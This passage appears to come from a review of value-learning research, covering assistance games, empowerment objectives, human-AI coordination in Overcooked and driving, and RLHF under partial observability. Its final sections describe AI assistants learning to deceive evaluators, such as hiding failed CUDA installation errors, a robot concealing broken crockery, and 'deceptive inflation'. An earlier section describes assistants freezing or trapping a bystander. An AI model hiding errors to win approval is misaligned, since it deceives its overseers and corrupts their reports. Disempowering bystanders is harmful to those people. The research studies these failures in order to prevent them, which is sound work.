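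The researchers needed a simulated human to train the assistant, so they compared eight models. Two planned their building by reinforcement learning alone. These two predicted real people's actions poorly and built much faster than people do, and the assistants trained with them did worst. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. AssistanceZero represents the human's goal explicitly, but it learned much of how goals lead to actions from examples.

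With this simulated human, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. Two assistants based on imitation each built less than 3 per cent. One predicted what a human builder would do next, much as code-completion tools do, and the other had extra training on recordings of an expert assistant. Those recordings covered only nine sessions, so the comparison is a weak test of how well imitation could do with more data.

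Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with the better-trained imitator, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert who could not see the blueprint. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it responded to correction. If AssistanceZero had built the walls too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

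### Measuring influence instead of inferring goals

Empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens later. It comes from information theory, and its basic ingredient is the mutual information between her present action A and a future state S:

I(A; S) = Σ P(a, s)·log₂[P(s | a) / P(s)]

The sum runs over all pairs of actions and future states. It is zero if her action makes no difference, and one bit if two equally likely actions lead to two different outcomes. The original definition of empowerment takes the maximum of this sum over all the ways she could choose her actions. If every action has only one possible outcome, this maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about.

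Suppose heavy boxes block both of Ana's cupboards. Whatever she does, she ends up with no drink, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If the robot moves one box, she can have one drink or none, which is 1 bit. If it moves both, she can have tea, coffee or nothing, which is about 1.58 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment will move both boxes, and this helps her whichever drink she wants.

The swap doesn't change this number, because Ana can still get tea, coffee or nothing, even though she is wrong about which door leads to which. The robot avoids drawing a false conclusion from her mistake, but it also has no reason to correct her, since telling her wouldn't raise the number.

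Keeping options open can also work against what someone wants. Suppose Ana is trying to give up smoking and asks the robot to lock her cigarettes in the cupboard for the evening. An evening without smoking is worth 2 to her and one with smoking is worth 0, but she smokes on half of the evenings when the cupboard is unlocked.

| Cupboard door | Empowerment | Average value of the evening |
|---|---|---|
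| Unlocked | 1 bit | 1 |
| Locked | 0 bits | 2 |

A robot that maximises her empowerment over the evening will leave the door unlocked. It might lock the door if it looked years ahead and predicted that smoking would leave her with fewer options. But its decision would then depend on how far ahead the designer made it look, not on her request itself. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a couple who want a child. Becoming parents would leave them with fewer choices of holiday, but they wouldn't want an assistant that prevented them from having the child.

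### Clearing a path and landing a spacecraft

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared empowerment with goal inference on a small grid. A simulated person headed for a goal hidden from the assistant, and only the assistant could move the heavy blocks in her way. In one set of trials, she started in the centre with a block on each side. The table gives her success rate and her average number of steps in successful trials.

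| Assistant | Reached goal | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.6 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when it started with a short, correct list of goals. Without one, it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither made progress. This was partly a fault in the assistant's model of her behaviour, since a better model might have treated her waiting as a clue. The empowerment assistant would have moved the block.

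Even this assistant needs to know something about the person. In another of the paper's examples, a robot controls four doors, one of which is too small for her to get through. Opening that door does not empower her, but the robot can tell this only if it knows her size.

The researchers also tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used. A copilot could change the player's commands but could not see the landing site. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations from each position and used the variation in the spacecraft's final positions as a rough substitute. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with a copilot trained with a bonus for this variation, and 17 per cent of the time with one trained without it.

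Both copilots had also received rewards for successful landings during training. The study therefore shows that an empowerment bonus can improve an assistant that is already rewarded for a task, but it doesn't show whether the bonus could replace that reward. When the bonus was too large, the copilot kept the spacecraft hovering and prevented the player from landing.

### Learning which actions matter

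Du's substitute becomes less reliable in complicated environments. Myers and colleagues instead used *effective empowerment*, which measures the influence of the actions a person actually takes:

E(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γᵗ·I(a_H,t ; s⁺ | s_t)]

On the right, the outer E averages over the ways play might go, a_H,t is the human's action at step *t*, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead that time tends to be.

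They estimated this with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones.

1. A network looks at a state and both players' actions, and learns to pick out the later state that really followed from among states that followed other moments.
2. A second network learns to do the same without seeing the human's action.
3. The difference between their scores estimates log[P(s⁺ | s, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s)], apart from a constant. It is large when her action made that future much more likely.
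4. A reinforcement learning program trains the assistant to maximise this difference.

On Du's grid with two blocks, the new method eventually did about as well as the old one but took longer to learn. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better, and the old method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then tried Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate people played the human cook. The table gives the average reward.

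| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the new assistant learned to wait until the human put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot. But reward inference did no better than random in that kitchen and much worse in the cramped room, so beating it is little evidence that the assistant would beat goal inference done well. The experiments also involved no real people.

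The assistant has no variable for the human's goal. But the states that follow her action depend on both the action and what she does next, so the networks have to learn something about where she tends to go. Myers and colleagues describe the learned features as encoding "which states the human may want to reach", which is close to an implicit model of her desires.

Effective empowerment depends on the actions a person actually takes, so it can also be zero for someone who gets exactly what she wants. If Ana always goes straight to the coffee, her action is completely predictable and carries no information, so her effective empowerment at that moment is zero. The measure makes more sense for someone whose goals vary, and the argument linking it to reward assumes that goals vary.

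### What the guarantee assumes about the person

Myers and colleagues prove that, when γ is close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e)·J

where E is effective empowerment, β is the reliability parameter from the Boltzmann rule, e is about 2.718, and J is the average reward the person obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rearranged, this says that J is at least (e/β)·√E. With β = 1 and E = 0.01, for instance, she obtains an average reward of at least 0.27. With β = 10, the same amount of empowerment guarantees only 0.027.

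The theorem has three main conditions:

- The person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over the states, so no state is more likely to be valuable to her than any other.
- She and the robot can behave in a way that gives every state some chance of occurring.
- She chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using the true expected value of each action given what the robot will do.

The first condition is a prior over desires and the last is a behaviour model, so together they form a minimal version of the model that the method was meant to avoid. The robot never uses either in its calculations, but a designer who relies on the guarantee has assumed both. Model-free reward learning involved a similar hidden assumption, that people have rational expectations. Ana breaks the last condition when she reaches for the wrong cupboard, because she acts on the value she expects rather than the true value.

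The first condition is unrealistic for nearly everyone, since people are far more likely to want a cup of coffee than coffee spilled on the floor. Myers and colleagues say that the argument can work for other priors if the objective includes a correction that favours the states people are more likely to value. But to make that correction, the designer has to know something about what people value. Even when all the conditions hold, J is an average over everything a person might want, so someone with a particular goal, such as keeping a cupboard locked, can still do badly.

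### Stopping where the programmer has a choice

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often begin well and then guess wrongly about what she is trying to do. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to write the predictable part and stop when she was likely to have a real choice to make.

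The researchers cut existing programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely the text that followed was. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. They reasoned that the influence of a programmer's next piece of text cannot exceed its unpredictability, so she loses little if the assistant writes the predictable parts. However, unpredictable text may also have little influence. For example, the name she gives a variable can be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does.

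In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to an untrained version of the same model that could suggest at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. The programmers accepted more of its suggestions (8.1 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent for the untrained version) and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Its suggestions were also about half as long on average, which may explain part of the preference.

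The assistant did not have to infer the program's purpose. But it learned when to stop from a language model's predictions of what a person would write, and such a model may well contain information about people's goals. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games that uses empowerment as a proxy for the human's unknown reward.

### When someone else is in the room

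An assistant that gives one person more control may take it away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, so that nobody else can plan their own work.

They tested this on small grids where a user and a bystander each tried to reach their own goals and an assistant moved boxes to help the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. For each set of abilities in the table, they generated 100 layouts and trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's goal. The figures are the shares of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

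| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the game. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her would not have helped the user.

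The largest difference appeared when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-based assistant froze her to keep her out of the user's way. The empowerment assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it estimated the user's future options, so it already allowed for her movements and had less reason to stop them. An assumption about the bystander's behavior, unrelated to what the user wanted, may therefore explain much of the difference.

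The researchers also tried maximising the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased her empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user obtained less reward as a result. This version gave both people equal weight. A designer who wanted different weights would have to decide whose options mattered more, and empowerment cannot settle that because it does not measure how much either person wants the things she would lose.

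## What have robots and game-playing agents needed in order to work with people?

The assistant that froze the bystander and the assistant that mostly left her alone differed partly in what they assumed she would do next. Any machine that works among people has to make some assumption about what they will do. It can draw on a model of what they want and believe, on recordings of what people have done before, or on practice with many different partners. Experiments with robots and cooperative games show how well each approach works. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the machine what counted as success, so it had to predict its partner's actions but did not have to learn what the partner valued.

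### Merging in front of another driver

The most direct comparison is the driving simulation by Swamy and colleagues. A robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with two trucks ahead, one in the middle lane and one in the right. A human driver is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot does best if it moves left in front of her and she slows down to make room. If it waits for her to pass, it loses time.

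The study compares a theory-of-mind learner with a black-box predictor and a model-free learner that learns by trial and error. The theory-of-mind learner assumes that the driver cares about five things, including progress, staying in lane and keeping away from other cars, and infers how much weight she gives each.

Swamy and colleagues first trained both predictors on recordings of the driver alone on the road, so neither had seen her react to another car. The robot using the theory-of-mind predictor still merged in front of her from the start, because someone who dislikes being close to other cars will probably slow down when one pulls in ahead. The black-box predictor predicted that she would not slow down, so the robot using it let her pass.

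The black box probably did not improve with experience because the robot never tried to merge, so it never saw the other driver make room and had no reason to try. Once the black box had examples of near-optimal driving, it did about as well as the theory-of-mind learner, but it needed roughly ten times as much data. The model-free learner needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse, partly because it started without any information about how cars move.

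The black-box learner might have succeeded with better exploration or with recordings of people merging in front of each other. Swamy and colleagues add that the theory-of-mind learner could have got stuck in the same way if its first estimates had not indicated that the driver would react. It did well because its starting assumption about people was true of this driver.

The researchers therefore built eight other drivers who broke the theory-of-mind learner's assumptions. One planned only a single step ahead, one panicked and stopped when a car came up close behind, and one tried to stay in front of the robot. Another had blind spots and could think a lane was empty when the robot was in it, but the theory-of-mind learner assumed she could see in every direction. It still did better than the black box when data were scarce. With more data, the black box caught up in most cases but did not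 overtake it. The researchers also tested learners trained with the original driver on the altered ones, and the theory-of-mind learner again generally did better.

Part of this was luck. The theory-of-mind learner overestimated how much the driver who wanted to stay in front would slow down. This error led the robot to merge, which earned more over the whole drive. A correct prediction would have made merging look like a bad idea, because the robot planned only a short way ahead. Several of the other altered drivers were simply slower, which made merging easy. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the robot came up behind the driver and had to get her to move aside, almost any prediction led to the right plan.

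Swamy and colleagues expect that black-box learners would usually perform best with enough of the right data. Their results are a poor reason to ignore blind spots, since a real driver who has not seen a car will not slow down for it.

### Cooking with strangers

Myers and colleagues tested their empowerment assistant in Overcooked, a cooking game often used to test whether an agent can work with a partner it has never met. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it in a dish. Both get 20 points for each soup.

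Carroll and colleagues wanted to know whether self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, would work as well for cooperation as it had for games like Go. They had reason to doubt it, because a partner's mistake can hurt an agent, while an opponent's mistake in a two-player competitive game can only help. In one of their examples, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 because its opponent chooses badly. When the players share a score, an agent that aims for 8 points can end up with 1 if its partner doesn't do her part.

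In Overcooked, the self-play agents learned habits that worked only when they played with each other. In a kitchen with two pots, they used just one and stood waiting for the human to serve soup from it while the human was filling the other pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

The researchers then recorded pairs of people playing and trained a network to copy what they did in each situation, a method called behaviour cloning. They trained a new agent to play with this network as its partner. In a study with 60 people, the new agent scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same in the other two. In some cases it did better with people than people did with each other.

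The imitation human is a black box like the one in the driving study, and building it required only about 16 recorded games per kitchen. In the two kitchens where it imitated people poorly, the new agent had little or no advantage. A planning program that relied on the imitation human got stuck in loops when it was paired with a slightly different one. The new agent's advantage was also smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them.

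In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent without the recordings. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three copies of each: one untrained, one half-trained and one fully trained. Agents from separate runs settle on different conventions, such as which side to pass on, and the three copies differ in skill. A final agent then learned to play with all 96, none of which could adapt to it. In a study with 114 people, participants served more soups with this agent than with a self-play agent or one trained with an imitation human, and they preferred it to both.

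The less skilled partners were essential. The table shows the average number of soups served in simulated games when the final agent had trained with all three copies and when it had trained only with the fully trained ones.

| New partner | All three copies | Fully trained only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation human | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

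The comparison with behaviour cloning was somewhat unequal, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and set half of the data aside for testing. But more recordings might not have been enough. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared imitation humans with real players in three kitchens and found that the imitations did not reproduce everything people did. Varied partners may therefore help an agent more than realistic ones. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for their own results and thought it unlikely.

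Strouse's agent has a memory, so it may form an implicit model of its partner as they play. But it cannot learn that the partner wants something other than soup, because the method needs a known, fixed reward function. Strouse and colleagues point out that they did not design their agents to infer people's preferences in general.

Later researchers looked for better kinds of variety in training partners and returned to using human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent that trained with partners whose conventions clashed. It was the only agent tested whose average score with people was higher than the 3.25 they achieved with an expert human partner, though the evidence for the difference was modest (p = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a network that generates new training partners and can learn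 from a combination of simulated players and a small amount of human play. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) combines generated partners with adversarial training, which searches for partners the agent handles badly. Its study with 40 people included a kitchen where the pair could make two dishes, so the agent had to cope with a partner who might be making either.

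### Partners who change

The imitation humans never learned anything during a game, and Strouse's training partners could not change either. Real partners do. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied this with two robot arms playing air hockey. The attacker always aimed away from the place where the defender had last blocked a shot. After each round, the defender worked out eight numbers, written z, to represent the attacker's strategy in the next one:

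z(next round) = E(record of the last round)

E is a neural network, and the researchers did not specify the possible strategies for it. They trained it together with a second network that had to use z to predict what would happen in the next round. The second network could predict well only if z captured whatever about the attacker affected what happened.

The defender learned to block 91 per cent of shots. A standard reinforcement learner without z reached 44 per cent by guarding one half of the table, and random movement blocked 18 per cent. The defender also learned to influence the attacker. When it received a bonus for blocking on the left, it drew 41 per cent of the shots to that side, while a version that considered only the current round faced shots spread evenly across the left, middle and right.

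The version that did not try to influence its opponent blocked 29 of 40 shots from a human expert who followed the same aiming rule, and the standard learner blocked 18. The full version was too fragile to play people because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when a human's shots were less exact. A result from one person following a rule is also weak evidence about people in general. *RILI* (2022) extends the method by training a robot with several partners who react to it in different ways and may replace one another without warning.

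The eight numbers are a narrow implicit model. They can indicate that the next shot will go left, but they need not distinguish an attacker who likes shooting left from one who thinks the right is well guarded, because the defender has to be in the same place in both cases.

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, represent a person's willingness to change plans as a single explicit number, α. In their task, a person and a robot have to carry a table through a door, and one of them has to face away from it. The robot should face the door because its sensor then has a clear view, but the person may not know this. If they turn the table in opposite directions, it does not move. In the model, a person who sees the robot following a different plan switches to it with probability α and otherwise keeps to her own.

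The robot starts with five possible values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), all equally likely. If the person keeps to her own plan once, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α, and the robot's average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If she does it again, the estimate falls to about 0.17. Once the robot is confident that she won't change her plan, it switches to hers, since that is the only way to get the table out of the room.

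In an online study with 69 people who had all preferred the worse plan, 57 per cent ended up following the adaptive robot's plan, while 26 per cent did so with a robot that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than one that never gave way, and no less trustworthy than the one that swapped roles.

In a pilot study, the robot had considered only the most recent step, and in 23 per cent of cases the robot and the person switched to each other's plans at the same moment, as in De Jaegher and Di Paolo's narrow corridor example. When the person then went back to her original plan, the robot inferred that she was adaptable, because it had just been following that plan itself. A memory of three steps was enough for the robot to recognise that she was being stubborn. Neither partner had intended the simultaneous switch, but the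 robot needed only a slightly better model of the person to handle it.

A robot carrying a table with someone has to take its partner into account. But when a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, only the arm moves anything, so a robot rewarded only for the result could ignore her. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) therefore penalized the robot for appearing to pursue a different goal from hers. To apply the penalty, the robot had to estimate both her goal and what she thought its goal was. The second estimate is an explicit variable for a belief.

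They tested this with 51 people who had to clear two bottles from a table. Of the 16 who worked with the adaptive robot, 12 followed its choice of bottle in at least one of three trials. When the robot followed the person instead, only 2 of 17 changed their choice. But the researchers had defined the better bottle as the one the participant had not chosen. The robot estimated what people wanted in order to decide how long to insist on the other bottle. A value learner with the same variables would have to distinguish a mistaken first choice from a real preference, and this model has no way to do that.

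### What the partner knows

In the table-carrying task, the person lacked a fact about the robot's sensor, but the robot did not have to work out what she knew. Other roboticists have built robots that do. In 2016, Devin and Alami had a robot estimate its partner's knowledge while the two carried out a shared plan. A household robot with such an estimate could tell Ana that the coffee had moved if she missed the swap and say nothing if she had watched it. A robot that tracked only the facts would have to announce every change or none. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, mention a similar system that estimates whether a child telling a story thinks the robot is listening.

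People also have beliefs about what a robot will do, and these can make it harder to infer what they want. Suppose a robot arm is packing boxes next to a walkway. A person will walk close by if she expects it to go on packing, but will keep well away if she thinks it may swing round. If the robot ignored her expectation, it might conclude from the detour that she wanted to go somewhere else. Brooks and Szafir therefore infer the expectation and the goal together, using the Bayesian theory of mind equation with a belief about the robot in place of a belief about the cupboards.

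The researchers tested this with 102 people, who moved a counter across a grid past a virtual robot. In different rounds the robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place or chased them. People's moves gave some indication of which of these they expected, but the inference was noisy. It may be noisier outside the laboratory, because the participants had learned beforehand exactly how the robot would behave.

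Neither system shows whether tracking a partner's mind makes a team work better. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one that built AutoToM) tested this with 68 people, each paired with an AI cook running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in a version of Overcooked where the pair makes burgers to order. In one condition, the model regularly read the history of the game and wrote a short account of the person's habits and plans, such as which orders they did first and which ingredients they liked to prepare. The agent then considered this account when choosing its actions. In the other condition, it skipped this step. The researchers also varied whether the human, the agent, both or neither could send messages.

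The theory-of-mind step made no significant difference to the team's score, but it made people feel that they understood the agent better and that it understood them better. They judged this mainly by the agent's actions, and tended to believe it understood them when those actions fitted in with theirs. Teams in which both sides could send messages scored lower than the others, and most participants found messages a burden while cooking.

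For value learning, the two results should be considered separately, because a person can feel understood by a machine that has not learned what she wants. The lack of an effect on the score is also weak evidence against modelling beliefs, because both players could see every ingredient, every order and each other's movements, which left almost nothing for either to have a false belief about. The other player's choice of burger remained hidden, since the recipes shared ingredients. Fixed rules also controlled much of the agent's behaviour, and GPT-4o mini is a weak model by current standards.

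### When is a model of the partner worth having?

These experiments differ in many ways at once, and none varied hidden information, novelty, the consequences of errors or the time to adapt on its own. Researchers could test hidden information more cleanly in the burger kitchen by putting the ingredients in cupboards, moving some while one player looks away, and comparing the agent with and without its theory-of-mind step. If the step still made no difference, that would count against tracking beliefs much more than the published result does.

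The black box had trouble on the road because nothing in its data resembled a merge. Strouse and colleagues trained their agent with 96 partners so that fewer people's behaviour would be unfamiliar to it. This works well for differences that arise in training without being designed, such as skill or which way a partner walks round a kitchen. The training set would include partners with out-of-date beliefs only if the designer had thought to hide information from them.

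A tenfold difference in data matters more when each error does more harm. If one learner makes 3 mistakes before it gets a task right and another makes 30, the extra 27 might waste a few minutes in Overcooked. On a road they could be 27 collisions, so the second learner would have to make its mistakes in a simulator, which is only as good as its model of the driver.

People and robots can adapt to each other over time. Over many breakfasts, Ana can get used to her robot's habits, and it can learn which door she tries after a morning out of the house, much as the air hockey robot learned where the next shot would go. A guest who opens the same cupboard to look for her medicine doesn't yet know how the robot behaves, and the robot has no record of her. It would have to work from what she could have seen since she arrived, or ask her what she is looking for.

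## What if the person judging the machine is mistaken?

So far, Ana's mistakes have been about what is in her cupboards, but she can also be wrong about what the robot has done. Suppose it breaks a cup while she is out and hides the pieces at the bottom of the bin. She comes home to a tidy kitchen and praises it. If the robot learns from her praise, it may learn to hide breakages.

When the robot offered Ana tea she didn't want, she could correct it by refusing, because she could see what was in the cup. But she cannot see the broken pieces, so she will praise the robot again the next time it hides some, and more feedback of this kind will make the problem worse.

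Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard method assumes that the evaluator sees everything that matters to her, but people who rate an AI assistant's answer often have not seen the web pages it read or the commands it ran. Lang and colleagues assume instead that she forms a belief about what happened and judges by the expected value:

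Σ B(s | o)·G(s)

Here *o* is what she observed, *s* is a full sequence of events that could have produced it, B(s | o) is the probability she gives that sequence, and G(s) is how much it is really worth to her. The standard method assigns this expected value to whatever actually happened.

### An assistant that can hide an error

In one example, an assistant has installed graphics drivers on a computer and can now try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. The evaluator sees only a log. If the installation fails, the log normally shows an error, but the assistant can suppress the message. The log then looks as if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers.

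Suppose installing CUDA succeeds half the time. To the evaluator, the drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10, while a failed installation subtracts 5 and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. When the log shows only the drivers, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after installing them and that it hid a failure. She therefore values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 5 − 1) = −2.

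| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value the standard method learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the drivers | Drivers | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers | −5 | −2 |

A hidden failure has a higher learned value than a visible one. Trying to install CUDA with errors hidden appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, compared with 3.5 with errors shown. The assistant therefore learns to hide errors, even though the true value of trying with errors hidden is only 3. The evaluator is already fairly suspicious, but hiding errors would lose its apparent advantage only if she thought a drivers-only log meant a hidden failure more than five times out of six.

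Now suppose the learner knows what she believes when she sees each log. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that she scores each log directly, that an untouched computer is worth 0, and that the values of separate steps add up. She gives −5 to a visible failure without the drivers and −4 to one with them, so the learner can tell that the drivers are worth 1. If *y* is the value of a hidden failure, her score for the drivers-only log means that

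0.5 × 1 + 0.5*y* = −2

and *y* must be −5. The learner has found the true value of a hidden failure, although the evaluator was never sure she was looking at one.

Even so, the assistant may choose to hide errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the evaluator thinks these two cases are equally likely, her score of 11 is the average of their values. She would give the same score if success were worth 12 with messages off and 10 with them on. Hiding errors would then be worth 3.5 and showing them 3. To rule this out, the learner needs further information, such as the evaluator saying that she doesn't care which command produced a successful installation.

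### Looking better and proving it

Lang and colleagues call the assistant's behaviour *deceptive inflation*. It makes the evaluator overestimate the results by more than the best policy would, so it looks better to her. They also identify *overjustification*, in which a system gives up real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating its results. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he has done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

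Another of their examples involves NumPy, a mathematics package whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The assistant can ask for a detailed report, but the evaluator would rather not read one. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 to her, a failed one is worth -1, and the installation works half the time. A detailed report lowers the value of a success by 1 and doesn't change the value of a failure. On average, a quiet installation is worth 2 and one with a report is worth 1.5.

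If the evaluator sees no message and thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that NumPy is installed, the quiet installation appears to be worth −0.25, so the assistant learns to print reports she does not want. If she puts the chance at 90 per cent, an empty log appears to be worth 4.5, so the assistant does better by not installing NumPy at all.

Lang and colleagues prove a result that assumes what happened completely determines what the evaluator sees, and that the learner has unlimited comparisons. Under these assumptions, any policy that is best by the learned values but not by the true ones must show at least one of these two failures relative to a truly best policy that scores lower by the learned values. The result also applies to methods that train a system directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

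Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator, using two settings for each. The standard method chose the wrong policy in all four cases, while a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs chose correctly in three. In the fourth, which used the CUDA numbers above, it still chose a policy that hid errors. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would leave the right policy ambiguous in that case too. Modelling beliefs therefore worked reliably only in the two NumPy cases, and the researchers had given the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs.

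A designer would know the evaluator's beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that knowing the beliefs exactly would leave no ambiguity about the values. A more basic difficulty is that they model the evaluator as assigning a probability to every possible sequence of events, and nobody reading a log thinks that way.

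### What the evaluator thinks she saw

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security hole. In one of their examples, an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball, but sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball. Given the information that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, a learning system could attribute their rewards to grasping.

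A *human belief model* has four parts:

- a set of features that the evaluator cares about
- a rule that gives the strength of each feature in what really happened
- a rule that gives the strength she believes each feature has, based on what she observed
- a set of possible weights, which say how much she likes or dislikes each feature

The true value of what happened is the sum of each feature's real strength times its weight. The judge's score is the same sum, but with the strengths she believes the features have. The learner knows the first three parts and looks for weights that reproduce her scores.

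Sometimes several sets of weights reproduce all her scores but imply different true values. Lang and Forré call this difference the *ambiguity*, and call a model *complete* if there is none. A model is guaranteed to be complete if adding and subtracting the combinations of features she believes she has seen can produce every combination that can really occur.

In another of their examples, an evaluator reviews pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. She never believes she is looking at one, so the machine can't infer from her scores how much she dislikes security holes. Even a reward function that rewards the machine for creating security holes would fit her scores.

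The ambiguity disappears if she also reviews a piece of code in which she does notice a hole. Suppose working code is worth 2 to her and a security hole costs her 10. She gives −8 to the code where she noticed the hole and 2 to the code where she missed it. A learner with the right belief model infers a weight of −10 for security holes and corrects the second score to −8. A learner that assumes she noticed both holes has two very different scores for the same features, and if it minimises squared error, it infers a weight of −5.

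### Covering an unknown belief model

A designer is unlikely to know exactly which features an evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a different model could replace the true one. They say that a model *covers* the evaluator's true belief model if, for any weights she might have, it has weights that give the same true values and the same scores. Its features can be quite different from hers.

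If a covering model is complete, any of its weights that reproduce the evaluator's scores will also give the true values. But a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model, and a very flexible one may leave much more.

They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a grid of four squares. The evaluator watches from below, so she can see whether each is on the left or the right but not which row it is in. She cares only whether the hand and button are on the same square, next to each other or diagonally opposite. A designer who doesn't know this could list all 16 arrangements, require rotated and mirrored arrangements to have the same reward, and assume that only pressing the button can earn a reward. This model covers the evaluator's and is complete.

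Without the requirement about rotations and mirror images, the model would still cover hers, but it would no longer be complete, because it would allow a reward function that added 1 for pressing in one arrangement and subtracted 1 for pressing in its mirror image. The two arrangements look identical from below, so her scores would not change. The designer therefore needs to know something about what the evaluator could plausibly value, though not her own categories.

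### Using a network's internal features

To build a covering model in practice, Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a large trained network as the features. The method would work as follows:

1. Adapt a copy of the network to understand the evidence about as well as the evaluator does, and give it what she saw.
2. Find weights on its activations that predict her scores.
3. Give the original network the full record of what happened, and apply the same weights to its activations.
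4. Train the assistant to maximise the resulting values.

In the code example, the adapted copy should miss the security hole that the evaluator missed, and the original network should notice it. The weights for security holes would come from code where the evaluator had noticed a hole.

The proposal relies on evidence that networks represent many human concepts linearly, meaning that a weighted sum of activations can indicate how strongly a concept is present. Researchers have found many such concepts using sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into features people can interpret. If the evaluator's features are among them, a simple set of weights could express what she values without anyone naming the features. Such a system would explicitly separate what happened from what the evaluator believes happened, but it would model those beliefs only implicitly.

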